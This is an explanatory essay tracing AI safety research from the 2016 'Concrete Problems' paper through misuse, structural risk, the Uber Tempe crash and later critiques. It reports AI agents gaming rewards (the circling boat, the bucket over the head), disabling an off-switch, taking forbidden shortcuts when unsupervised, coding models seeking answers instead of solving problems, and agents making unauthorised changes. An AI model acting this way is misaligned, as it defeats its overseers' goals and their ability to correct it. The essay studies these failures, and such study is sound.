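Amodei and colleagues had also considered penalising an agent for having the power to cause change, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no use for the water there. The best-known measure of such power depends on how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives its owner very little power, because pressing it or not leads to only two outcomes.

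### Reward hacking and the boat race

A robot that hacks its reward earns points without doing its task, whereas one that breaks a vase while working still does the task. The cleaning robot might close its eyes, or make new messes to earn points for clearing them up. If its designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

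The best-known example came six months after the paper, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. An agent learned to play the video game *CoastRunners*. Human players understand the game as a boat race, but it awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

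The learning worked very well, but OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the game's score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to shaping rewards, the small bonuses that designers give along the way because a single reward at the finish is hard to learn from. These bonuses can change which behaviour earns the most reward unless they have a particular mathematical form. Roughly, they must cancel out whenever the boat returns to an earlier position, so that going in circles earns nothing.

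The boat race harmed nobody, so it was a demonstration rather than an accident. It showed that the mechanism can occur in an ordinary system even when nobody is trying to cause it, but not how often this happens in systems that matter.

Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking is a general problem rather than a set of individual mistakes that designers could fix by writing better objectives, because the same few causes recur across very different systems. One cause is that a robot sees its surroundings only through imperfect sensors. Another is that the reward has to exist somewhere physical, such as a circuit or a person's judgement, and a capable agent might tamper with it. Their many partial remedies included capping the reward, combining several measures that are hard to cheat simultaneously, and planting deliberate loopholes as tripwires. A cap would not help with the robot that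 closes its eyes, and a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a tripwire and avoid it while cheating elsewhere.

OpenAI proposed having agents learn from people. An agent that imitates human players would finish the race, because nearly all human players try to. A very small amount of human feedback might also have stopped the boat from circling.

### Oversight on a budget

Human feedback takes a lot of time. The owner of the cleaning robot might really care about how satisfied they would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can do such an inspection for every training run, so designers use quicker signals, such as whether the owner looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible.

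Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this by hiding the reward most of the time. In one suggested experiment, an agent would see its reward in only 10 per cent of its attempts, and researchers would measure whether it learned nearly as fast as an agent that saw every reward. To do well, the agent would have to learn which easily measured signals predict the reward, which is harder to measure. It might learn that asking "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for a full inspection, and later that looking for dirt is an even easier one.

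They thought this arrangement might even encourage openness. If the real reward comes from a careful inspection, hiding dirt under the rug makes the owner's pleased expression a less reliable guide to that reward, so the robot has a reason not to do it. This argument depends on inspectors checking under the rug, and it weakens as the work becomes harder for people to judge even with careful inspection.

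### Learning in a world that can break

Even with a perfect objective, a system that learns by trial and error can cause accidents by trying actions whose results it doesn't yet know. A bad attempt in a video game loses a few points, but a robot helicopter can crash. Engineers often guard against this with a fixed rule, such as one that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Fixed rules work when the dangers are few and known in advance, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every way in which a system running a power grid might fail.

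They therefore looked for more general methods. A system can practise in a simulator, or limit free exploration to situations where it could recover from the worst possible action, as a drone can when it flies high above the ground. It can also use what it already knows to choose safer actions. For example, a person who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

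Distributional shift occurs when the conditions a system meets after training differ from its training examples. Some of the six had built speech recognition systems and had seen those trained on clear recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident in their wrong answers. The six wanted a system to usually do well in new conditions, and to detect when it was doing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask for help.

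One established method gives more weight to kinds of training example that are more common in the new conditions. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the van's training images shows a cargo bike, but in the new city the figure is 1 in 50. Counting each of those images 20 times corrects for the difference. This works only if the correct answer for a given image is the same in both cities, which nobody can check without labelled images from the new one. The weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few images, and it cannot correct for cargo bikes if the training set contains none.

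### The borders of the 2016 programme

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems that are important but outside its scope. A footnote distinguishes attacks on a legitimate system (security), as when a criminal tries to fool a face recognition program, from attacks using a system the attacker controls (abuse), as when a criminal trains a program to break into websites. Later writers mostly call abuse "misuse".

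The paper's definition of an accident excludes security and abuse, because in both cases somebody wants the harm, but it does not exclude fairness problems. If a company builds software to pick the best job applicants, and the software learns from past decisions to reject qualified women, the result is harmful and nobody intended it, so it counts as an accident under that definition. The paper left fairness out because other researchers were already working on discrimination, and Amodei and colleagues admit that many of the neighbouring topics overlap with accidents.

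Accident research also drew on methods from security. A learned reward function can be vulnerable to the same small, carefully chosen distortions that attackers use to fool image classifiers. Amodei and colleagues treated an agent's exploitation of such a distortion as a kind of reward hacking and suggested borrowing the defences developed for classifiers.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper by researchers at DeepMind, introduced a set of simple tests for problems like these. Each test takes place on a board of at most 10 by 10 squares, on which an agent moves one square at a time. In most of the tests, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step.

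Each world has a reward that the agent sees and learns from, and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call the test a robustness problem if the two scores are the same, since the agent only has to cope with difficult conditions. They call it a specification problem if the scores differ, because the reward leaves out something the designers want.

They trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, called A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world.

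| World | Kind of problem | Temptation or danger | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Specification | A button disables the agent's off-switch | A2C pressed it; Rainbow ignored it |
| Side effects | Specification | The quickest route pushes a box into a corner for good | Both ignored the damage |
| Absent supervisor | Specification | A forbidden short cut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present | Both took it when unsupervised |
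| Boat race | Specification | Moving back and forth earns as much as completing laps | Both moved back and forth |
| Tomato watering | Specification | A bucket over the head makes every plant look watered | Both used the bucket |
| Whisky and gold | Robustness | A drink gives 5 points but makes most later moves random | Rainbow drank; a variant of it learned not to |
| Lava | Robustness | The safe crossing moves by one square after training | Both failed badly |
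| Friend or foe | Robustness | A helper or an opponent decides which box holds the prize | A2C did almost perfectly; Rainbow ended up predictable to the opponent |
| Island | Robustness | Water destroys the robot | Both reached the goal, after entering the water more than 100 times |

The side-effects world closely resembles the vase example. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same world and reports that the safe route earns 43 points on both the visible reward and the hidden score, while the unsafe route earns 45 on the visible reward but only 35 on the hidden score. An agent that maximises visible reward will therefore give up 8 points of real performance to gain 2 points of reward.

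The agents failed the specification tests, as Leike and colleagues expected, because they never saw the hidden score and their algorithms had no means of guessing it. A critic could call the tests unfair, since the agent in the boat race gets no indication that it should complete laps. Leike and colleagues replied that real designers also leave things out, and that a good agent should follow the spirit of its instructions. The worlds are therefore useful for testing future methods, but the failures are weak evidence of how dangerous the two algorithms were.

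The lava world is more informative because its reward was correct. After a million training steps, the agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the altered version. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

Leike and colleagues argued that specification problems should have priority over robustness problems. An agent that falls into lava, a robustness failure, loses reward, so further learning pushes it to improve. An agent with a bucket over its head gains reward, so it has no reason to take the bucket off. This argument is sound but limited, because outside a simulation a robustness failure may hurt somebody before it is corrected.

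The gridworlds also revived concerns that the 2016 paper had played down, because Leike and colleagues chose the problems with very powerful future systems in mind. The off-switch world illustrates Omohundro's argument on a small scale, and the researchers connect the absent-supervisor world to Bostrom's treacherous turn. They left out scalable oversight because they found it too difficult to express in a gridworld.

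Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later gave four language models text versions of the same games without explaining the aim. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up moving between two squares, while a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before acting completed laps. Telling a weaker version of Qwen3 to complete laps helped it considerably, so part of its failure came from not knowing the aim. Training smaller models on the visible reward made the problem worse. They immediately learned to move back and forth and never tried a lap, so their reward rose while their hidden score stayed near zero.

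### Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, adding assurance to the two categories in the gridworlds. Specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during its operation. The division appeared in the first post of a new company blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. *Safe Machine Learning*, the programme of a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adopted the same division.

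For the delivery van, specification would include putting overtaking distance into the score. Robustness would include recognising cargo bikes in low winter sun. Assurance would include recording close passes, finding out why they happen, and being able to stop the whole fleet.

The 2016 list had sorted problems by what causes an accident. Assurance instead covers how people notice and correct a fault, whatever its cause. Leike and colleagues had put the off-switch problem under specification because the visible reward gave agents a reason to disable the switch. The workshop moved it to assurance because people need a working switch whichever part of the design has failed.

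The new division also included topics that the 2016 paper had left to others. The workshop listed fairness under specification, and privacy and model interpretability under assurance. "Friend or foe" had already included an opponent among the robustness problems. The three categories therefore describe engineering tasks more than they distinguish accidents from other harms. That probably helped them spread, since an engineer can work on robustness without first asking whether the disturbance will come from the weather or from an attacker. CSET uses the same categories to explain AI safety to policymakers.

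### The five problems in 2026

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) still describes the 2016 paper as the classic statement of the modern AI safety problem, and all five problems in that paper remain open.

Side effects now occur more in office software than in the broken-vase scenarios of early research. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, since superseded, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8 per cent of successful runs, the model also made changes that the user had not authorised. Most of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On clear requests, the rate was 4.1 per cent.

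Reward hacking has become a common problem in training. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every model tested on hard, unseen programming problems tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out. The AI developer Anthropic says that such behaviour becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance.

Scalable oversight has made progress in experiments. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), for example, criticism from a weaker model improved a stronger one. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight methods in production.

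Recent evidence on safe exploration is limited. The four large models that Çağatan and Zhao tested crossed the island almost perfectly without any training there, but most of the smaller models trained by trial and error learned to head for the water, because drowning early lost them fewer points than wandering.

Distributional shift still causes large drops in performance. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared 16 models on the same tasks with and without hazards in their surroundings, and the hazards lowered their pass rates by 38.2 percentage points. The most damaging hazard was an instruction from someone other than the person who set the task, which could come from either an attacker or a confused colleague.

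## Misuse and structural risk are set apart, 2018 and 2019

Amodei and colleagues left deliberate harm out of their 2016 programme. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues, a group of 26 that included Dario Amodei and Roman Yampolskiy, made it the whole subject of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that AI safety research deals with unintended harm and said they would deal with intentional harm. They drew on a workshop in Oxford a year earlier that brought together specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

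### Malicious use and its limits

Brundage and colleagues focused largely on how AI reduces the skilled labour that attacks require. Without it, a criminal can send a crude message to a million people, or research a few victims and write each of them something convincing. An AI system that does the research and the writing lets the criminal send convincing messages to many people. More people can then carry out attacks, they can attack more often, and they can pick victims who were not worth the effort before. Brundage and colleagues also expected new kinds of attack, such as swarms of thousands of small drones that no team of human pilots could steer.

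"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) sorted the threats into digital security (automated hacking, imitated voices), physical security (armed drones, self-driving cars that attackers cause to crash) and political security (mass surveillance, targeted propaganda, faked video). It urged AI researchers to treat their work as "dual-use" (useful for both good and harmful ends) and to consider assessing some results for risk before publishing them.

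"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) defined malicious use in deliberately loose terms, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". This covers both an operator who aims a self-driving delivery van at a cyclist and a stranger who alters what its sensors detect. Later writers have often separated the two, using "misuse" for the intentional use of AI for harmful ends and treating attacks on AI systems as a matter of AI security. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A developer can make the van's sensors harder to fool, but that wouldn't stop an authorised operator from using the van to hurt someone.

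Harm also has to be judged from someone's point of view, since few people who do harm call their own aims harmful. Brundage and colleagues judged it from the victim's point of view, so a government that uses AI to track dissidents is a malicious user even if its officials believe they are keeping order.

The 2018 report considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It also left out indirect effects, such as mass unemployment, and harm that arises when actors without malice interact. For example, competing groups might neglect safety to get ahead of one another, or conflicts might escalate because autonomous weapons act so fast. Brundage and colleagues called such threats real and urgent but beyond their scope. These threats did not fit easily into accident research either, because every system involved might work as its designers intended. Allan Dafoe,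 one of the report's 26 authors, took up these cases a year later with Remco Zwetsloot.

### The last link in the chain

By early 2019, many writers on AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, either the system that misbehaved or the person who misused it. Policy then concentrates on the same link, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits.

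Both categories also rest on the assumption that a change in one actor's behaviour would remove much of the risk. In a case of misuse, the malicious person could have had different motives or no access to the technology, while in an accident the engineer could have been more patient, competent or careful.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. As an invented example, suppose 100 skiers cross a slope in a day, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance of at least one avalanche is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. With one fewer skier, it is still 99.4 per cent. On a gentler slope, where each skier's chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance with all 100 skiers is 1 − 0.999^100, or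 9.5 per cent.

Competition can also produce the same result. If the maker of the delivery van refuses to shorten its winter tests, a rival with untested vans may win the contracts, and cyclists will meet about as many untested vans as before.

The argument applies to many situations but not all. An attacker with very rare skills, or a developer far ahead of everyone else, can't easily be replaced, so changing that one actor's behaviour could matter a great deal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not estimate how common each kind of situation is.

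### Railway timetables and nuclear submarines

Their historical example was the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railways contributed to it because armies travelled by train, on schedules so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that feared an attack could not easily take a small precaution and wait, and its neighbours had little time to find out whether it was arming for defence. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for proving its importance.

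AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. Deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back with weapons that survive a first attack. AI could help a country collect and analyse enough data to track submarines and missiles that used to be safe from attack. A government that fears losing its weapons to a surprise strike has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. That fear may be enough to cause escalation, whether or not anyone can really find the submarines. A calmer leader would face the same pressure. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if no AI system were involved in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is.

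In both examples, technology changes the structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that shape people's decisions. Their other examples include markets where AI favours the largest companies, and surveillance that becomes worthwhile once AI makes personal data cheap to collect and use.

Structural conditions also influence AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. More engineering knowledge would not remove that competitive pressure.

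The table sets out the experts and remedies that go with each perspective.

| Perspective | Whose behaviour has to change | Experts | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person who intends harm | Specialists in other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology | Review before publication, limits on access, punishment |
| Accident | An engineer or developer | Machine-learning scientists and engineers | Systems that people can interpret and that cope with new conditions |
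| Structure | Many actors at once | Social scientists and historians | Regulation, liability law, shared norms, treaties |

Structural remedies are the hardest to put in place. The parties have to agree on what the problem is and what limits to set, and they need ways to detect and punish violations. Within a country, legislatures and courts can impose rules on every company at once, if regulators have the money and competence to enforce them, but no authority can do the same to rival states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which states agreed to despite their rivalries.

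### The crash in Tempe

Their main example of structure affecting AI was the fatal Uber crash. At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a modified Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road away from any crossing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign legal blame.

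| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Continued in its lane |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle | Continued in its lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Continued in its lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
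| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, even though she had been crossing steadily for several seconds. It then assumed either that she was stationary or that she would travel along her lane as traffic does. It also had no setting for a pedestrian trying to cross away from a crosswalk.

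Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing in the middle of the block. The fault is therefore more like the flawed requirements that Leveson blames for most software accidents than like distributional shift.

### Two sets of brakes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe blamed engineers who, to protect the car's image, had switched off a brake that could have prevented the crash. The NTSB finished its investigation nine months later, and its findings complicate their account because the car had two emergency braking systems.

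Volvo had built an automatic emergency braking system into the car, but it shut down whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave technical reasons for this: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

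The other system was Uber's own. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It then braked hard only if this could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

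Removing the delay would not have prevented the collision because, according to the NTSB, the car would by then have had to brake harder than Uber's limits allowed. One limit let the deceleration grow by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking at that limit for the whole of the last 1.2 seconds would have cut the car's speed of 43 mph by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, in addition to the slight slowing already under way for a planned turn.

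Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore seem to have combined what Volvo's braking system could do with the motive for restricting Uber's. Volvo's system might well have saved Herzberg, but the reasons on record for disabling it are technical. Uber restricted its own system to avoid needless braking. That system recognised the danger too late to stop within its limits, so the commentators who first blamed the car's perception were partly right.

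The NTSB does not mention competitors or the chief executive as a reason for either decision, and the evidence for that comes from the press. Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, cite employees and internal documents for the claim that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a test ride planned for about April 2018. *Uber self-driving team was preparing for CEO demo before fatal crash* (2018), a summary of the same investigation, reports that in November 2017 the company asked engineers to aim for no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and two days later announced that the car would no longer brake or swerve hard on its own.

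Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* relays a New York Times report that Khosrowshahi had considered closing Uber's self-driving unit. Its cars were struggling to travel 13 miles between interventions by the operator, while Waymo, a competitor, had reported more than 5,500 miles in California. Khosrowshahi told staff that the press investigation did not truly reflect the unit, but he also said "We have screwed up", as Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* records.

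The two explanations are compatible. A car that brakes for nothing has raised a false alarm and given its passenger a bad ride. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018) had already given Uber's reason as reducing "erratic vehicle behavior", which could mean either. Pressure from above could explain why the company suppressed the braking instead of delaying the road tests until false alarms were rarer. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had also solved the technical obstacles to using Volvo's brakes by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority. The structural explanation is therefore plausible, but it rests on journalists' sources and not on the official findings.

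### Technical, human and organisational causes

The technical causes were software that lost track of a person whenever it reclassified her, narrow limits on braking, and the lack of a working backup.

The NTSB named human failure as the probable cause of the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Herzberg's decision to cross there at night, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, also contributed.

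People are very bad at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works. The NTSB calls the resulting inattention "automation complacency" and notes that it gets worse as the machine gets more reliable. This operator had completed the same route 73 times.

Uber made such inattention more likely and harder to catch. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Matousek reports that some employees warned managers that a lone operator might lose concentration, while Uber maintained that the second person had been there to record feedback, not for safety. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the camera facing the operator. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB attributed the weak oversight of operators, poor risk assessment and lack of measures against complacency to an inadequate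 safety culture.

It also looked beyond the company and found that Arizona did not require developers to apply for approval before testing with an operator on board. Safety reports to the federal government were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. These findings come closest to a structural cause in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because they concern rules that apply to every developer.

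The crash only partly fits their claim that changing one actor often leaves the risk unchanged. The operator's behaviour explains much of Herzberg's death, but much less of the risk of another. An attentive operator would probably have saved her, but a different operator might not have been attentive. Uber's infrequent checks had caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Arizona stopped Uber's tests after the crash, but other developers could still test there as Uber had.

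Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, added a statement that the crash "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable. He was using the word in its everyday sense of an event nobody could have foreseen. The term "AI accident" also covers unintended behaviour that designers could easily have predicted but failed to prevent.

### A category or a way of looking

If the Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, "structural risk" may not be a third kind of event. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that it is primarily a perspective for examining how incentives make harm more likely, even among competent people who mean well. This perspective applies to both accidents and misuse. For example, researchers might release a language model because their careers depend on publishing, and propagandists might then use it.

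On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, since any risk can be examined in this way. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. Assessing claims such as David Krueger's, that most extreme risk from AI is structural, first requires a definition of structural risk.

Clarke and Whittlestone still found two groups of risks worth naming. One is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The other is risks that hardly seem to be about AI but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war after submarines become easier to find. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse, and both contain cases that are neither. In one such case, companies and armies hand more and more control to AI systems because any that refused would fall behind. In a later comment, the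 post's author was more sceptical of sorting risks at all. Things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three, so assigning each case to whatever was "mostly" responsible is unclear and adds confusion.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risk into three classes: "antecedent structural causes", "antecedent system causes" and "deleterious feedback loops". The first two roughly follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. The third covers influence in both directions at once, as when competition leads companies to release AI systems early and those systems then intensify the competition. Kilian describes accidents and misuse as more immediate risks that these larger forces influence, so an event can be called an accident and also have structural causes.

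Treating structural risk as a strictly separate category makes accidents hard to count. Suppose an insurer studies ten crashes in which a van's software misread the road, and finds that in eight of them the maker had cut back its testing to keep up with a rival. If structure is a perspective on risk, the insurer can record ten accidents, eight of which had structural causes. If every crash must go into a single category, the insurer has to decide whether the software or the competition was the main cause of those eight, and the facts do not settle that where the crash would not have happened without both.

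Some harm from AI has neither an accident nor misuse as its immediate cause. When thousands of properly working vans crowd cyclists off the kerb, or a government strikes first because it fears for its submarines, an investigator will find no AI system that behaved in a way it shouldn't have and nobody who used one against a victim. "Structural" works as a category for such harm, and official reports now discuss some of it as "systemic risks".

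## Objections to the accident category, 2020 to 2023

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked analysts to look at structure as well as accidents and misuse. From 2020, other critics questioned the accident category itself. Some objected to what accident researchers studied, and some to the word "accident". Others doubted that anyone could sort harms by who intended them.

### Three problems from the 2016 list and four real cases

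Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute, thought that few researchers had checked their lists of safety problems against real disasters. Their paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), which dates from a 2020 workshop, matched real cases to three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had listed in 2016.

| Problem on the 2016 list | Real case | What the list missed, according to Raji and Dobbe |
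|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | Fatal crashes of a Tesla on Autopilot (2016) and an Uber test car (2018) | Whether people made proper use of the safety measures |
| Negative side effects | Netflix's exposure of customers' viewing records | Harm that a company knowingly accepts, and harm done in building a model |
| Scalable oversight | IBM Watson's advice on cancer treatment | Whether machine learning suited the task at all |

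The Tesla crashed near Williston, Florida, when a lorry drove across the highway in front of it. The software did not distinguish the lorry's white side from the bright sky, so the car never braked, and the driver died. Raji and Dobbe thought that this fault, like the Uber car's failure to recognise a pedestrian, explained less about the crash than it seemed to, because both companies were using public roads to gather data for unfinished software and should have expected it to fail. It was harder to explain why the safety measures didn't help. Researchers had worked on systems that a person can safely interrupt, and the Tesla driver could have taken over at any moment, but relied too heavily on the car to be ready. Similarly, Uber had camera footage but rarely watched it.

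Amodei and colleagues described a side effect as something the designer forgot to forbid, like the broken vase. Raji and Dobbe replied that harm to one group is sometimes convenient for the group that builds the system. For example, Netflix used customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe doubted that the company would have backed down without the unusually strict US law protecting video records. They also counted harm that occurs before a model makes any decision, such as low pay for the people who label disturbing images.

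A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on Watson, an automated adviser. Privacy law made patients' records unavailable, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles. But cancer specialists sometimes change treatments on very little evidence. In 2018 the guidelines for treating lung cancer changed after a new drug was approved on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Four cases would not have changed Watson's advice. The 2016 paper would treat this problem as a search for a better substitute for the true objective. Raji and Dobbe suggested first asking whether machine learning suits the task. Watson did better with genetic data, which laboratories record consistently.

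Some of these matches are loose. The two crashes are clearly accidents. But Netflix itself, not an AI system, exposed the records, and Amodei and colleagues had put privacy outside their scope. The Houston project closed before any physician relied on it to treat a patient, so it was an expensive failure that injured no one. The NTSB listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors in the Uber crash, but Raji and Dobbe wrote that it had declared the company's safety culture the official cause. Dobbe (2022) later reported the finding correctly in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*.

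The crashes still support the main complaint, but that complaint is about the research programme. The 2016 paper's broader definition of an accident covers a manager's neglect as well as a bad reward function. The paper leaves out managers only when it sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong.

Raji and Dobbe also wanted people to judge accidents by the effects on everyone concerned, not only by the designer's intent, which would change the concept. If a company builds a video service to keep teenagers watching for hours, and it does, the service has worked as intended and the harm is no accident. If the word "accident" covered such cases, it would mean any harm that somebody objects to. It seems better to keep the narrow meaning and accept that a system can be free of accidents and still be bad for people.

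### Dobbe's case for system safety

Dobbe, by then at Delft University of Technology, developed a fuller alternative from seven lessons in Leveson's work. The first is her distinction between reliable parts and a safe system. Dobbe's example is software that predicts where crime will happen. Researchers can remove bias from the model's output, but police officers still decide whom to arrest, and their arrests become the data for the next model.

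In a hypothetical city, two districts have equal crime, but the police send 20 of their 30 patrols to the first out of habit. Each patrol makes one arrest a week, so the records show 20 arrests in the first district and 10 in the second. A model trained on these records predicts that two-thirds of arrests will be in the first district, and the police again send 20 patrols there. The next week's arrests match the prediction exactly. A test of the model's accuracy would not detect the fault, which lies in the feedback loop between the model and the patrols.

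Dobbe also doubted that a low probability of failure makes a system safe. Training a system to make fewer errors makes dangerous outputs rarer but does not rule them out. Dobbe preferred to first identify the states a system must never enter, then make somebody responsible for preventing each one. After the Tesla crash, this would mean either making sure the software can detect a crossing lorry or restricting it to roads where failing to detect one cannot kill anybody.

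Following Leveson, Dobbe set four conditions for controlling a process safely. The controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of it. Dobbe found several of these conditions unmet in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system relied on information it should not have used, nobody had modelled what a false accusation does to a family, and there were no safeguards.

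*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a model sorts cases.) One of its examples is a US healthcare model that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients with equivalent conditions had cost less to treat, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but overlooked the effect of this choice. The example supports the call to study organisations, since other people in the process might have caught the mistake. But it is also a clear case of a wrong objective, the first kind of design error on the 2016 list. The systems view therefore adds causes to the older account without replacing it.

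Dobbe admitted that the method would be hard to apply because AI systems are flexible and can fail in many ways. That flexibility matters most for general-purpose models. A benefits office can list the states it must avoid much more easily than can the developer of a chatbot that millions of people use for unrelated purposes.

### Does "accident" excuse negligence?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, published in January 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger objected to classifying existential risks ("x-risks"), meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, as either accidents or misuse. Krueger (2023) expected companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stopped them, as they tend to do with any technology whose harms fall on outsiders. If a catastrophe followed, he argued, the developers would have known of the danger or should have known.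 He thought that calling it an accident would suggest that nobody could have predicted it, while calling it misuse would suggest a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thought that ordinary, somewhat selfish people would be responsible, because they accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

Several readers replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more forgiving, since it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but worried that blaming developers would make people think that more careful developers were the whole solution, when incentives would keep pushing developers to be less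 careful. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, noted that President Carter's commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island" assigned plenty of blame in its report.

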